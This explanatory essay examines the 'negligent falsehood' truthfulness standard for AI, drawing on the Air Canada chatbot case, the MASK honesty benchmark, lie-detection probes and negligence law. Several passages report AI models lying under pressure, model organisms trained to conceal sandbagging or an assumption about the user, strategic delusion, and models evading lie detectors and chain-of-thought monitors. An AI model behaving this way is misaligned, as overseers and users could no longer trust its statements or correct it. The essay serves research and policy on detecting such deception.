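# Avoiding negligent falsehood as a truthfulness standard for AI

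## What a negligent falsehood is

A negligent falsehood is a false statement that an AI system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues (2021) proposed avoiding negligent falsehoods as a standard for chatbots and other systems that produce language. A system can meet the standard and still make mistakes that reasonable checking would not have caught. Applying the standard requires judging whether a statement is true and what the system could have known, but not what the system believed or whether it has beliefs at all.

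A dispute over an airline ticket shows the sort of error at issue. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. This was wrong, and the reply itself linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights, applied for the refund and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Rivers (2024) found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

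Falsity alone seems too little to make such an answer a fault, since careful people state falsehoods too. Deceit would be enough, but nobody in the case showed that there was any. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of program the chatbot was, and Rivers decided the claim without any finding on what the chatbot believed or intended. Rivers judged the company's care instead. Air Canada had the right rule on its own website, and a customer had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another. Evans and colleagues ask a similar question about the statement itself, namely whether an AI system could have recognised it as probably false.

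### Truthfulness, honesty and lying

A falsehood is a statement that does not match the facts, regardless of who makes it or why. A system is truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and a judge checks this by comparing its statements with the facts. A system is honest if its statements match what it believes, so judging its honesty requires learning something about its inner state.

A system can be truthful in this sense without being knowledgeable. If it answers "I don't know" to every question, it states no falsehoods about the subjects in question, but it is useless. One of the paper's authors made this distinction in *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question-and-answer session in October 2021. By then, researchers had tuned language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) to answer general-knowledge questions correctly, but the author knew of nobody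 who had tuned one to avoid falsehoods.

A speaker can be honest and still say something false, or be dishonest and say something true. Suppose an airline pays no refunds after travel, and a clerk tells a customer about the rule.

| | What the clerk says is true | What the clerk says is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The clerk believes it (honest)** | Knows that refunds end with the trip, and says so | Misremembers the rule, and says in good faith that refunds stay open |
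| **The clerk does not believe it (dishonest)** | Wrongly thinks that refunds stay open, but says they end with the trip, to save the airline money | Knows that refunds end with the trip, but says they stay open, to sell a ticket |

Many definitions count a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it is false and makes it in order to deceive. By those definitions, both clerks in the bottom row lied, although one of them happened to tell the customer the truth. Evans and colleagues start from a narrower sense, "the use of verbal falsehoods to deceive", which excludes that clerk. A truthfulness rule instead covers the right-hand column, so it applies to the clerk with the bad memory as much as to the cheat. The paper also calls a speaker "undeluded" if their beliefs are accurate. The forgetful clerk is honest but deluded, so more honesty would not have helped the customer.

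The paper also changes the meaning of lying for AI systems. Its abstract puts "lie" in scare quotes and uses it for "falsehoods that are actively selected for". This selection happens in the process that shapes the system. For example, if a developer trains a sales assistant to maximise completed purchases, and false claims about battery life sell more phones, training will favour those claims. They can be called lies without identifying a belief or an intention in the program. Calling them lies still requires evidence about how the system came to make them, which a customer with only a screenshot does not have.

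### The definition and its wording

*Truthful AI* is a 96-page paper by researchers from OpenAI and two University of Oxford institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. In the post announcing it, one co-author gave two reasons for working on the subject. First, there might be a window in which to set standards for how AI systems use language, and higher standards could improve what the public knows and how well people coordinate. Second, truthfulness was a more concrete target than "avoiding AI risk", but similar enough in structure that researchers and policymakers would learn from the attempt. The paper sketches institutions to test systems and judge their statements, but it does not offer a finished regulation. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a co-author wanted more groundwork on building and recognising truthful systems first, and described much of the paper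 as an attempt to open that conversation.

Under this standard, an AI system must avoid negligent falsehoods, or "negligent suspected-falsehoods" in full. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this.

The definition applies to each statement separately. A chatbot that gets 999 refund questions right and the thousandth carelessly wrong has still produced one negligent falsehood, though its record may matter to anyone deciding whether to use it.

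The phrase "unacceptably likely to be false" implies a threshold for the probability of error, but the definition doesn't specify one. A one-in-fifty chance of error may be tolerable for the year of a film but would be alarming for the dose of a heart drug. Deciding what is unacceptable therefore requires a judgement about the stakes, so two judges who agree on the probability of error may still disagree about whether a statement breaches the standard.

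A falsehood is negligent only if the system could feasibly have recognised the statement as doubtful, whether or not it did. This requirement separates carelessness from bad luck. The Air Canada reply clearly meets it, because the linked page stated the contrary rule. Evans and colleagues allow a judge to consider what other AI systems can do, so that a developer gains nothing by building an ignorant one.

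The longer name includes "suspected" because judges, such as a tribunal or a testing laboratory, cannot check a statement directly against the truth. They rely on documents, experts and measurements, so when they call a statement false, they are reporting where the evidence points. A statement can therefore break the standard and later prove true, and a real falsehood can pass because the judges share the mistake.

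*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a long critical reply on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, takes up the second possibility. It reserves "truthful" for AI that makes only true statements, and calls AI "credible" if it rarely states egregious untruths. It argues that judges can measure only credibility, so a standard meant to require truthfulness will in practice require credibility, and developers will then optimise for whatever convinces the judges. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. The reply therefore distinguishes strictly between "negligent falsehood" and "negligent suspected-falsehood", and objects that *Truthful AI* sometimes fails to do so.

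The critic is right about the name, because a negligent falsehood must be false, while a negligent suspected-falsehood need only have looked false to a competent checker. How much this difference damages the standard depends on the subject. Anyone trying to persuade a judge of a wrong refund rule will have little success when the airline has published the right one. But on a contested point of nutrition science, a claim that convinces a panel could be far from correct.

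### Between two other standards

The proposal falls between two simpler rules a legislator could adopt: one that forbids AI systems only to lie, and one that forbids them to state any falsehood. Five cases, all involving an airline's chatbot, show where the three rules give different results.

| Case | Only lies forbidden | Negligent falsehoods forbidden | Every falsehood forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
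| **A lie.** Training on ticket sales has favoured false promises, and the chatbot tells a customer that refunds stay open after travel | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| **A careless error.** Nothing favoured the false answer, but the chatbot gives it although the linked page rules refunds out | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| **An error no one could then have caught.** The chatbot repeats the published rule an hour after the airline changed it and told nobody | No breach | No breach | Breach |
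| **A lucky guess.** With no information about a partner airline's rule, the chatbot states one flatly, and it proves correct | No breach | No breach on the strict term; breach if "suspected" is part of the rule | No breach |
| **A line of fiction.** In a story that the customer asked for, a dragon refunds every ticket | No breach | No breach | Breach, unless the rule exempts fiction |

The standard exists to catch careless errors. A ban on lies would not cover them, and it would not have covered the answer Moffatt received unless someone could show that Air Canada or its software had some part in favouring the false version. A ban on every falsehood would cover careless errors, but the chatbot that repeated a rule its airline had withdrawn without notice would also be in breach. Since no amount of care can prevent that kind of breach, the safe course under such a ban would be to answer as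 little as possible.

Whether an error counts as negligent also depends on what AI systems can detect at the time. A mistake that no system could have detected in 2021 may be one that a later system detects in a second by looking up the source. The same definition therefore becomes stricter as systems improve. Evans and colleagues see the possibility of raising standards over time as an advantage of AI over human speakers.

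Whether the lucky guess counts as a breach depends on the word "suspected". There is a good argument that it does, because the chatbot had no grounds for its answer and gave the customer no warning, and the same habit will eventually produce a falsehood. A tester who does not know the partner airline's rule would flag the answer for these reasons. But once everyone knows the answer was right, a complaint about it looks odd, and no customer has lost anything. A body that tests systems before release therefore has more reason to count such guesses as breaches than one that hears complaints about harm.

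### What counts as a statement

Evans and colleagues concentrate on assessing explicit claims, which they call narrow truthfulness. Even explicit claims need some interpreting. The false part of the Air Canada reply was grammatically a request that customers who had already travelled and wanted to apply for the reduced rate "kindly do so within 90 days". Any sensible judge would take this as a claim that such customers qualify, although read literally it asserts nothing. The judge would also have to assess the reply's opening claim separately, because it was true that the airline offers reduced bereavement fares.

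This kind of interpretation has limits. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* describes a user who has come to treat the output "Kittens are cute" as news of a nuclear launch. If a system outputs those words when there has been no launch, it badly misleads the user, and checking whether kittens are cute would not reveal this. The same critic gives a more ordinary example, the remark that Steve is the kind of man who would wear slippers to a baseball game. People who hear it revise many guesses about Steve, few of them about footwear. Some of those guesses may become more accurate and others less, and the critic doubts that there is a clear way to say when the remark as a whole is misleading. The definition of a negligent falsehood does not directly cover either case.

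The standard may cover stories indirectly, because it also applies to what a system says about itself. A user who suspects that a story was meant to change their mind can ask the system whether it was. The answer is an explicit claim that a judge can assess, unlike the story. This kind of questioning is called truthfulness amplification. One critic thinks it unreasonable to expect every user to ask such questions wherever they are needed, and sees more promise in having specialists ask them during pre-release testing, so that the answers can protect all users.

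Hedging changes what a statement claims. "The refund period is 90 days" is false if the period is 30. "I think it is 90 days, but check the fare page" claims much less, so a judge will find it harder to fault. When judges cannot settle a question, Evans and colleagues suggest treating overconfident statements about it as negligent and letting sufficiently unconfident ones pass. Their example of overconfidence is "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment." The system would pass if it said that minimum-wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and that many people read the evidence differently.

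A reader who commented on the *Truthful AI* announcement saw a difficulty in this, since people often disagree about whether a question is controversial. A partisan may think the other side is arguing in bad faith and so see no need to hedge. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* raises the opposite worry, that a hedge can itself mislead. Suppose a system with a record of expertise on a topic says it has no idea about it, then reports the consensus. Its user may conclude that the matter is less settled than it looks, or that the experts have fallen into groupthink. The standard partly answers this worry. "I have no idea" is a statement about the system, and a judge can test it by asking the question in other ways and seeing whether the system answers well. That would expose false modesty, but it would not help where the doubt is real and the user reads too much into it.

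*Truthful AI* does not discuss quotation separately, but its reasoning about systems that report surveys or arguments also applies. "The airline's website gives 90 days" is a claim about the website, so it is true if the website gives that figure, even if the figure is wrong. An invented quotation is false even if the opinion it expresses is sound. A system could abuse this standard by attributing every doubtful claim to somebody else. To prevent this, a judge has to consider whether an ordinary user would take the report as an endorsement.

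Fiction does not violate the standard as long as readers can tell that it is not meant to describe the world. Where the context does not make this clear, a caveat can. Most jokes are acceptable for the same reason. A white lie, however, works only if the listener believes it. Telling a nervous speaker that nobody noticed a mistake, when everybody did, is a false statement and easy to recognise as one, so anyone who wants to let AI systems tell white lies has to add an exception to the standard.

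The paper does not discuss role-play by name either. Role-play is best treated like fiction, but users step in and out of it. Someone who asks a chatbot playing a ship's surgeon to describe an amputation wants a story. If the same person then asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, they may act on the answer, so the reply is a statement whatever character the chatbot is playing.

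## Why judge statements rather than beliefs

A simpler rule would forbid an AI system from asserting anything it does not believe. People often judge each other this way, and forgive a clerk who misremembers a refund rule more readily than one who invents it. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues concluded that such an honesty rule would not be enough by itself, although they thought certifying some systems as honest could be part of a wider standard. They had several independent reasons for judging statements instead, and research since 2021 has supported some more than others.

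### What an outsider can check

A truthfulness standard that outsiders enforce should judge statements rather than beliefs, because outsiders must be able to tell when an AI system has broken it. They can check a statement against the facts, but they have no dependable way to tell whether the system believes it.

To show how hard it is to check beliefs, Evans and colleagues imagine a developer who wants a system that can lie without failing an honesty test. The developer could build one so hard to interpret that nobody can say what it believes. Training could also produce such a system unintentionally, if lying earned the system more reward and the honesty checks worked only on systems people could interpret.

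Many methods of lie detection also require access that outsiders lack. They read the numbers inside a model as it runs, which requires a copy of the model or the developer's help. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats lie detection as an audit in which the evidence depends on the auditor's level of access. A customer with a complaint has only the text of the reply, but can show that it was wrong by comparing it with the airline's fare page.

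The other half of the argument, that outsiders can check statements against the world, holds for refund rules but not for every topic. Judges need to understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, but they expected this to change. Once a system knows more than its judges, they must either penalise claims they cannot verify, which wastes the system's knowledge, or accept them, which leaves it free to lie. Someone who could read the system's beliefs could catch it lying even about a proof that no human understood. So this reason for judging statements holds only while judges can keep up with the system, perhaps with help from other AI systems they trust.

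Evans and colleagues also rejected a rule against falsehoods that cause damage. Judges would have to trace a statement's effects long after it was made, and they would miss people who never noticed they had been deceived. Moffatt knew he had not received his refund, but a voter misinformed by a chatbot about a candidate may never find out.

### Doing without a theory of belief

There is no agreed account of what it means for a language model to believe something. Judges would need such an account, or a workable substitute, to apply a rule about belief, but they can already check whether a refund rule is in force. Evans and colleagues expect that it will become useful to ascribe beliefs to some AI systems. They suggest choosing beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Judges can apply a truthfulness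 rule to statements before anyone has worked out how to do this.

Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Shanahan compares its knowledge to that of an encyclopedia, which contains facts but makes no judgements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) discuss both views in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and reply that training a model to predict words does not rule out beliefs, because tracking the truth may be a good way to predict words. They regard the question as largely empirical. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that a model trained to predict the next word cannot represent the world.

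The lack of a theory of belief is a weaker objection to an honesty rule than it first appears, because judges might manage without one if they had enough evidence. Courts already decide what people believed without such a theory, because people leave so much evidence of it. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who keeps investing in the S&P 500, an index of American shares. We can infer that this person expects the index to rise, even if they never say so. A chatbot that produces only text leaves less evidence of this kind, though one that also books flights or moves money would leave more.

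Even if judges could measure beliefs, they would still have to decide whose beliefs count. *Truthful AI* describes a company spokesperson who sincerely tells the public something that other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, even though the spokesperson has not. An AI product may similarly combine several models. For example, one model might search the airline's website and discard the fare page, and another might write a false reply from what is left. It is unclear which of them could have lied under an honesty rule. With a truthfulness rule, judges could hold the company that built the product responsible if the product as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

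### Careless errors and convenient beliefs

A customer who relies on a chatbot's false statement about refunds loses the same amount whether the chatbot lied or made a mistake. A standard meant to protect people who rely on AI systems should cover both, but an honesty rule covers only lies. Evans and colleagues call truthfulness more demanding than honesty because a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed" to be honest, while an honest system could be wrong about everything.

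An honest and undeluded system must be truthful, since it believes whatever it states, and whatever it believes is true. A truthful system is probably honest, because a system that often asserted things it disbelieved would have to be wrong about every one of them to state only truths. But honesty isn't guaranteed, since a clerk who tries to deceive a customer and accidentally gives the right rule has made a true statement dishonestly.

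That reasoning applies to a system that states no falsehoods, but the proposal forbids only negligent ones. A system better informed than any the judges can compare it with could knowingly state a falsehood that they cannot show was avoidable. So although the standard covers careless errors that an honesty rule would miss, it does not guarantee honesty.

An honesty rule also has a loophole that Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". Suppose a developer rewards a sales assistant for selling phones and penalises it whenever a lie detector finds that it disbelieves its own claims. Customers buy more phones if they are told, falsely, that the battery lasts two days. The assistant would lose sales by telling the truth and be penalised for lying, so it scores best if it believes the false claim. Under a truthfulness rule this belief would not help, because the judge would test the battery.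 Evans and colleagues add that a developer could plant such a belief deliberately and use the system only where the belief misleads customers without causing the system much trouble.

This argument is theoretical, but lie-detection research has run into a related difficulty. Researchers often work with "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, for example by hiding something from the user. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of these models for the UK's AI Security Institute and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex, with no belief either way. An honesty rule that punished only lies would excuse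 the model in both of these cases, even though it would still be telling users something false.

### Negligent falsehoods as a research target

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for the same standard, but as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aligning AGI means making AI with broad, human-level abilities do what people want. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he proposed building language models that are as useful as competing models but rarely state negligent falsehoods.

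Hilton's argument depends on the difference between a capability failure and an alignment failure. In a capability failure, a model gets something wrong because it cannot do better. In an alignment failure, it could do what its developers want but does something else. Many falsehoods are capability failures, so a model could produce fewer falsehoods just by knowing more. A negligent falsehood is one that a model should have been able to avoid, so it is a clear case of an alignment failure.

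He also thought that developers could aim to make negligent falsehoods extremely rare. They could not do this for all falsehoods, since anyone can get a model to say something false by asking about things at the edge of its knowledge. His provisional target was that 99.9% of a system's unhedged claims in ordinary use should not be negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers without special knowledge of the system should be unable to get one from it in ten exchanges.

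The most obvious drawback, as Hilton acknowledged, is that negligence is harder to judge than falsehood. He was content to work on falsehoods that were plausibly negligent. That is reasonable in research, where misclassifying an error wastes some effort, but a regulator who wanted to fine a company would need a firmer test.

One commenter worried instead that researchers might get honest answers to more than 90% of human questions and then dismiss the rest, even though the hard part of alignment lies in questions unlike those in training. Hilton replied that he intended to use adversarial training, in which researchers search for tasks that make the model fail and train it to do better on them. The commenter doubted that more labelled examples of this kind would prepare a model for a very different future.

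The definition Hilton borrowed also does not match his purpose. *Truthful AI* defines negligent falsehood by what an AI system could have recognised, and that need not be the system that made the statement. If a small chatbot gets a question wrong that nearly every other system gets right, judges may call its answer a negligent falsehood even if the chatbot was unable to do better, which would make the error a capability failure. A regulator may be happy to penalise the developer anyway, but a researcher studying alignment would want to set that case aside.

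### What an honesty test adds

The best argument for looking at beliefs is that they help predict what a system will do next. If a chatbot misreads a fare page, it will probably stop giving the wrong answer once somebody makes the page clearer. If it reads the page correctly and misstates the rule to sell tickets, it may make other false claims wherever they help sales, including where nobody checks. People who judged each reply on its own would call both falsehoods negligent. Cooney and colleagues similarly argue that one harmful act by a dangerous system may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but evidence that the system also had a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more such acts.

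A test of truthfulness can hide the difference between accuracy and honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often treat tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". A model can improve on such a test by learning more facts while remaining just as willing to lie.

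MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is meant to measure honesty separately. Each of its 1,500 cases is about a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", which sets up a situation where the truth is inconvenient, and record its answer. They also ask it about the proposition three times neutrally, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model identifies the answer given in each reply, and a program compares the answers.

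Ren and colleagues treat a model's neutral answers as its belief if those answers are consistent, and count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. They do not count evasion under pressure as a lie, nor any answer from a model that has no consistent belief.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some cases ask the model to misstate well-known facts, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or produce disinformation. Others test whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already stated. The remaining kind needs no test of belief, because the model's instructions contain the relevant facts but encourage it to tell the user something else.

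Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, the newest of them from early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can gain knowledge without becoming more honest, which a truthfulness test alone might not reveal.

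Two checks support the measurements, though neither is conclusive. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated results 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure and let it admit to lying. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

It is less clear that MASK measures belief. Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued that no prompt can take a model outside the context the prompt creates. A model may give a textbook answer to a plain question for the same reason it gives spin when asked for a press statement, because each suits the request. Ren and colleagues answer this kind of doubt with consistency checks, which they report larger models pass more often. That is some evidence of belief, but a model that merely repeated textbooks when asked a plain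 question would pass as well. MASK's main finding, that many models can give the right answer in one setting and give a wrong one in another, does not depend on resolving this doubt.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

Researchers look for a model's beliefs in its internal workings so that they don't have to rely on its answers. A language model converts each piece of a sentence into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether the sentence is true. A probe that worked on every kind of sentence might reveal what the model took to be true even when its output was false.

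Levinstein and Herrmann tested two probing methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b. One, developed by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. After training on other subjects, the probes classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53% to 60%. The probes had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

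Burns and colleagues devised the other method, contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It pairs a statement x with its negation, and trains the probe to assign them probabilities that add up to 1, with one of the two close to 0. For each pair, training tries to minimise

(1 − p(x) − p(not x))² + min{p(x), p(not x)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe for giving both sentences a probability near one half. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes scored well on this measure but classified statements with only 50% to 57% accuracy. Most had learned to tell which sentences contained a negation.

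Better probes might avoid these mistakes, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that consistency alone can identify truth. The probability that x is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. A probe that tracked this mixture of truth and popular opinion would therefore pass the consistency test. Labels do not solve the problem either, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be ones that people commonly believe or can find in a textbook.

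Even an accurate probe might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but he does not believe them or act on them. Something in a model should therefore count as a belief only if the model uses it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation of belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model.

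Cooney and colleagues give a partly encouraging reply. They tested four lie detectors on 31 models of very different sizes:

- a language model that reads the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer
- a probe trained on ready-made factual statements, paired with prompts that encourage honesty or deception
- a probe that reads the model's internal state as it answers the question "did you lie?"
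- a classifier that uses its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions

When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. This suggests that signs of lying become easier to find as models improve.

Three of the four detectors did much worse when the lying came from training rather than prompts. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as deliberately poor performance on maths questions in English. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not read the chain of thought scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained ones. The fourth, which did read it, scored 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the hidden belief was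 visible in the reasoning.

Testing a lie detector requires known lies, and knowing that a statement is a lie requires some other way of finding out what the model believes, so some selection of test cases is hard to avoid. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs, although they may be useful alongside other tools.

Role-play and deliberate evasion also make lies harder to detect. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned in training to evade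 the paper's own method of reading hidden knowledge, and recommends combining that method with other checks. An honesty rule would give an unscrupulous developer a reason to train models to evade detection. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because some models can mislead people without stating falsehoods, as Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

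In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a new way to read some of a model's inner states, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures how a model's internal activity affects its later output, averaged across many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to the small part of human thought that people can report and reason with. In a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that these concepts occur in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

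The Jacobian lens could help investigators identify which concepts a chatbot had ready to use when it gave a false answer, but this wouldn't establish what the chatbot believed. If the lens showed that "refund" and "90 days" were ready to use, an investigator would still have to find out whether the model believed the 90-day rule was true, believed it was false, or was only considering it.

Chain of thought, one of the more promising sources of evidence about a model's beliefs, has become less dependable. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor this model through its chain of thought, compared with GPT-5.6. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it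 told the model to do so, and that it has not seen the model hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also found that Astra, though harder to monitor, was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Other developers could go further. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly. They feared it would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning people can't follow at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without one, a rule that relied on the chain of thought would depend on design choices that each developer can change. For now, evidence about beliefs is more useful for investigating a system than for deciding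 whether a statement broke a rule.

### Whether "feasible to recognise" brings belief back

A falsehood is negligent only if an AI system could feasibly have recognised that it was too likely to be false. Recognising something sounds like a mental act, so this condition might seem to require examining the system's inner states, which the standard was meant to avoid.

*Truthful AI* avoids most of the inquiry into what a system believes. It says judges should consider what information the system had access to, how well AI of the time could understand the topic, and what standards of evidence apply. They should ignore why the system made the statement and how capable or careful that particular system was. The question is closer to what a competent system would have recognised, much as courts in negligence cases consider what a reasonable person would have done.

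It can still be unclear what information a system had. The Air Canada chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule, but a fact that appeared somewhere in a model's training text is harder to classify, because the model may not have retained it. One way to check is to ask the model a plain question, as the MASK researchers do. Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and lying replies, uses a similar comparison. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* explains that the dataset counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Judges can make the same comparison without calling the model's usual answer a belief. A right answer in a neutral setting is good evidence that the model could have avoided the falsehood.

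The following cases apply both tests to the question of whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%.

| Answer to a plain question | Answer under pressure | Result in MASK | Result under the negligence standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (true) | No (false) | Lie | Breach, since the model could give the right answer |
| No (false) | No (false) | Honest but inaccurate | Breach if AI systems could feasibly have known better |
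| No (false) | Yes (true) | Lie | No breach, since the statement is true |
| Inconsistent | No (false) | No belief, so no lie | Breach if AI systems could feasibly have known better |

Beliefs still matter when a system talks about itself, because the truth of a claim such as "I don't know whether you are a man or a woman" depends on the system's inner state. Evans and colleagues call such claims "self-regarding". They accept that, without reliable tools for looking inside a system, judges would have only indirect evidence about these claims, and often not enough of it.

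Cooney and colleagues trained one of their model organisms to assume that the user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked directly, it replied that it had no information about this. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it wrote "je suis allée" and "contente", the forms a woman would use of herself. One translation is weak indirect evidence, because a translator has to choose some form. But if a judge asked for many translations and the model kept choosing the feminine, the judge would have grounds to doubt the denial without looking inside the model. This test would not work on a system that also concealed its assumption when translating.

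## What negligence law contributes

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The person suing does not have to show that the defendant lied, meant harm or even knew that something was wrong. That makes negligence a natural model for judging AI statements by a standard that doesn't depend on what the system believes. Only part of it transfers, because courts use negligence to compensate people for losses, while *Truthful AI* would count a careless falsehood as a breach even if it caused no loss.

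### The four elements

A claimant in negligence usually has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and loses if any of them is missing.

| Element | What the claimant must show | In a claim about a false AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | The defendant had to take care towards people like the claimant | An airline owes care to customers who ask its chatbot about fares, but perhaps not to a stranger who sees a screenshot of the reply |
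| **Breach** | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have | The airline never compared the chatbot's answers with its own fare rules |
| **Causation** | The breach led to the damage in a reasonably foreseeable way | A comparison would have exposed the error, and the customer bought a ticket because of it |
| **Damage** | The claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law recognises | The customer paid the full fare and got no refund |

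The negligent-falsehood standard keeps a version of breach, adds the requirement that the statement be false or appear so, and drops the rest.

Negligence law requires two causal links when the harm comes from words. The defendant's carelessness must have caused the falsehood, so a developer that skipped its tests isn't liable for an error the tests would have missed. The falsehood must then have caused the loss, usually because somebody believed it.

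Developers may also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm because the particular chain of events was too novel or obscure to predict. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, anticipates this defense and argues that accepting it would put responsibility in the wrong place. The same reasoning applies to false statements. Anyone who builds a chatbot can predict that it will sometimes invent accusations, even though nobody could predict that it would accuse one particular radio host of embezzlement.

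### The reasonable person

In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a farmer stacked hay near the edge of his land after people had warned him that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, and should not suffer for lacking intelligence. The judges rejected this argument because it would have meant a different rule for every defendant, and asked instead what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

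Lawyers call this an objective test because it measures conduct against an external standard. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe it as a duty that people must meet regardless of what they know or intend. Ignorance is no defence if a reasonable person would have known better, but knowledge can still make a defendant's position worse. For example, an airline that has received complaints about a wrong answer has less excuse for repeating it than one that has received none.

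Courts adjust the reasonable person standard to the defendant, comparing a surgeon with a competent surgeon and a child with other children of the same age. They may also weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm, which American lawyers call the Hand formula.

*Truthful AI* treats a poorly informed system much as the judges treated the farmer, and makes no allowance for its ignorance.

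### Careless words and reliance

Courts were slower to award damages for careless words than for careless acts. A false statement can cost any number of readers money, whereas a falling wall can injure only the people near it. Judges have therefore limited who can sue over a false statement.

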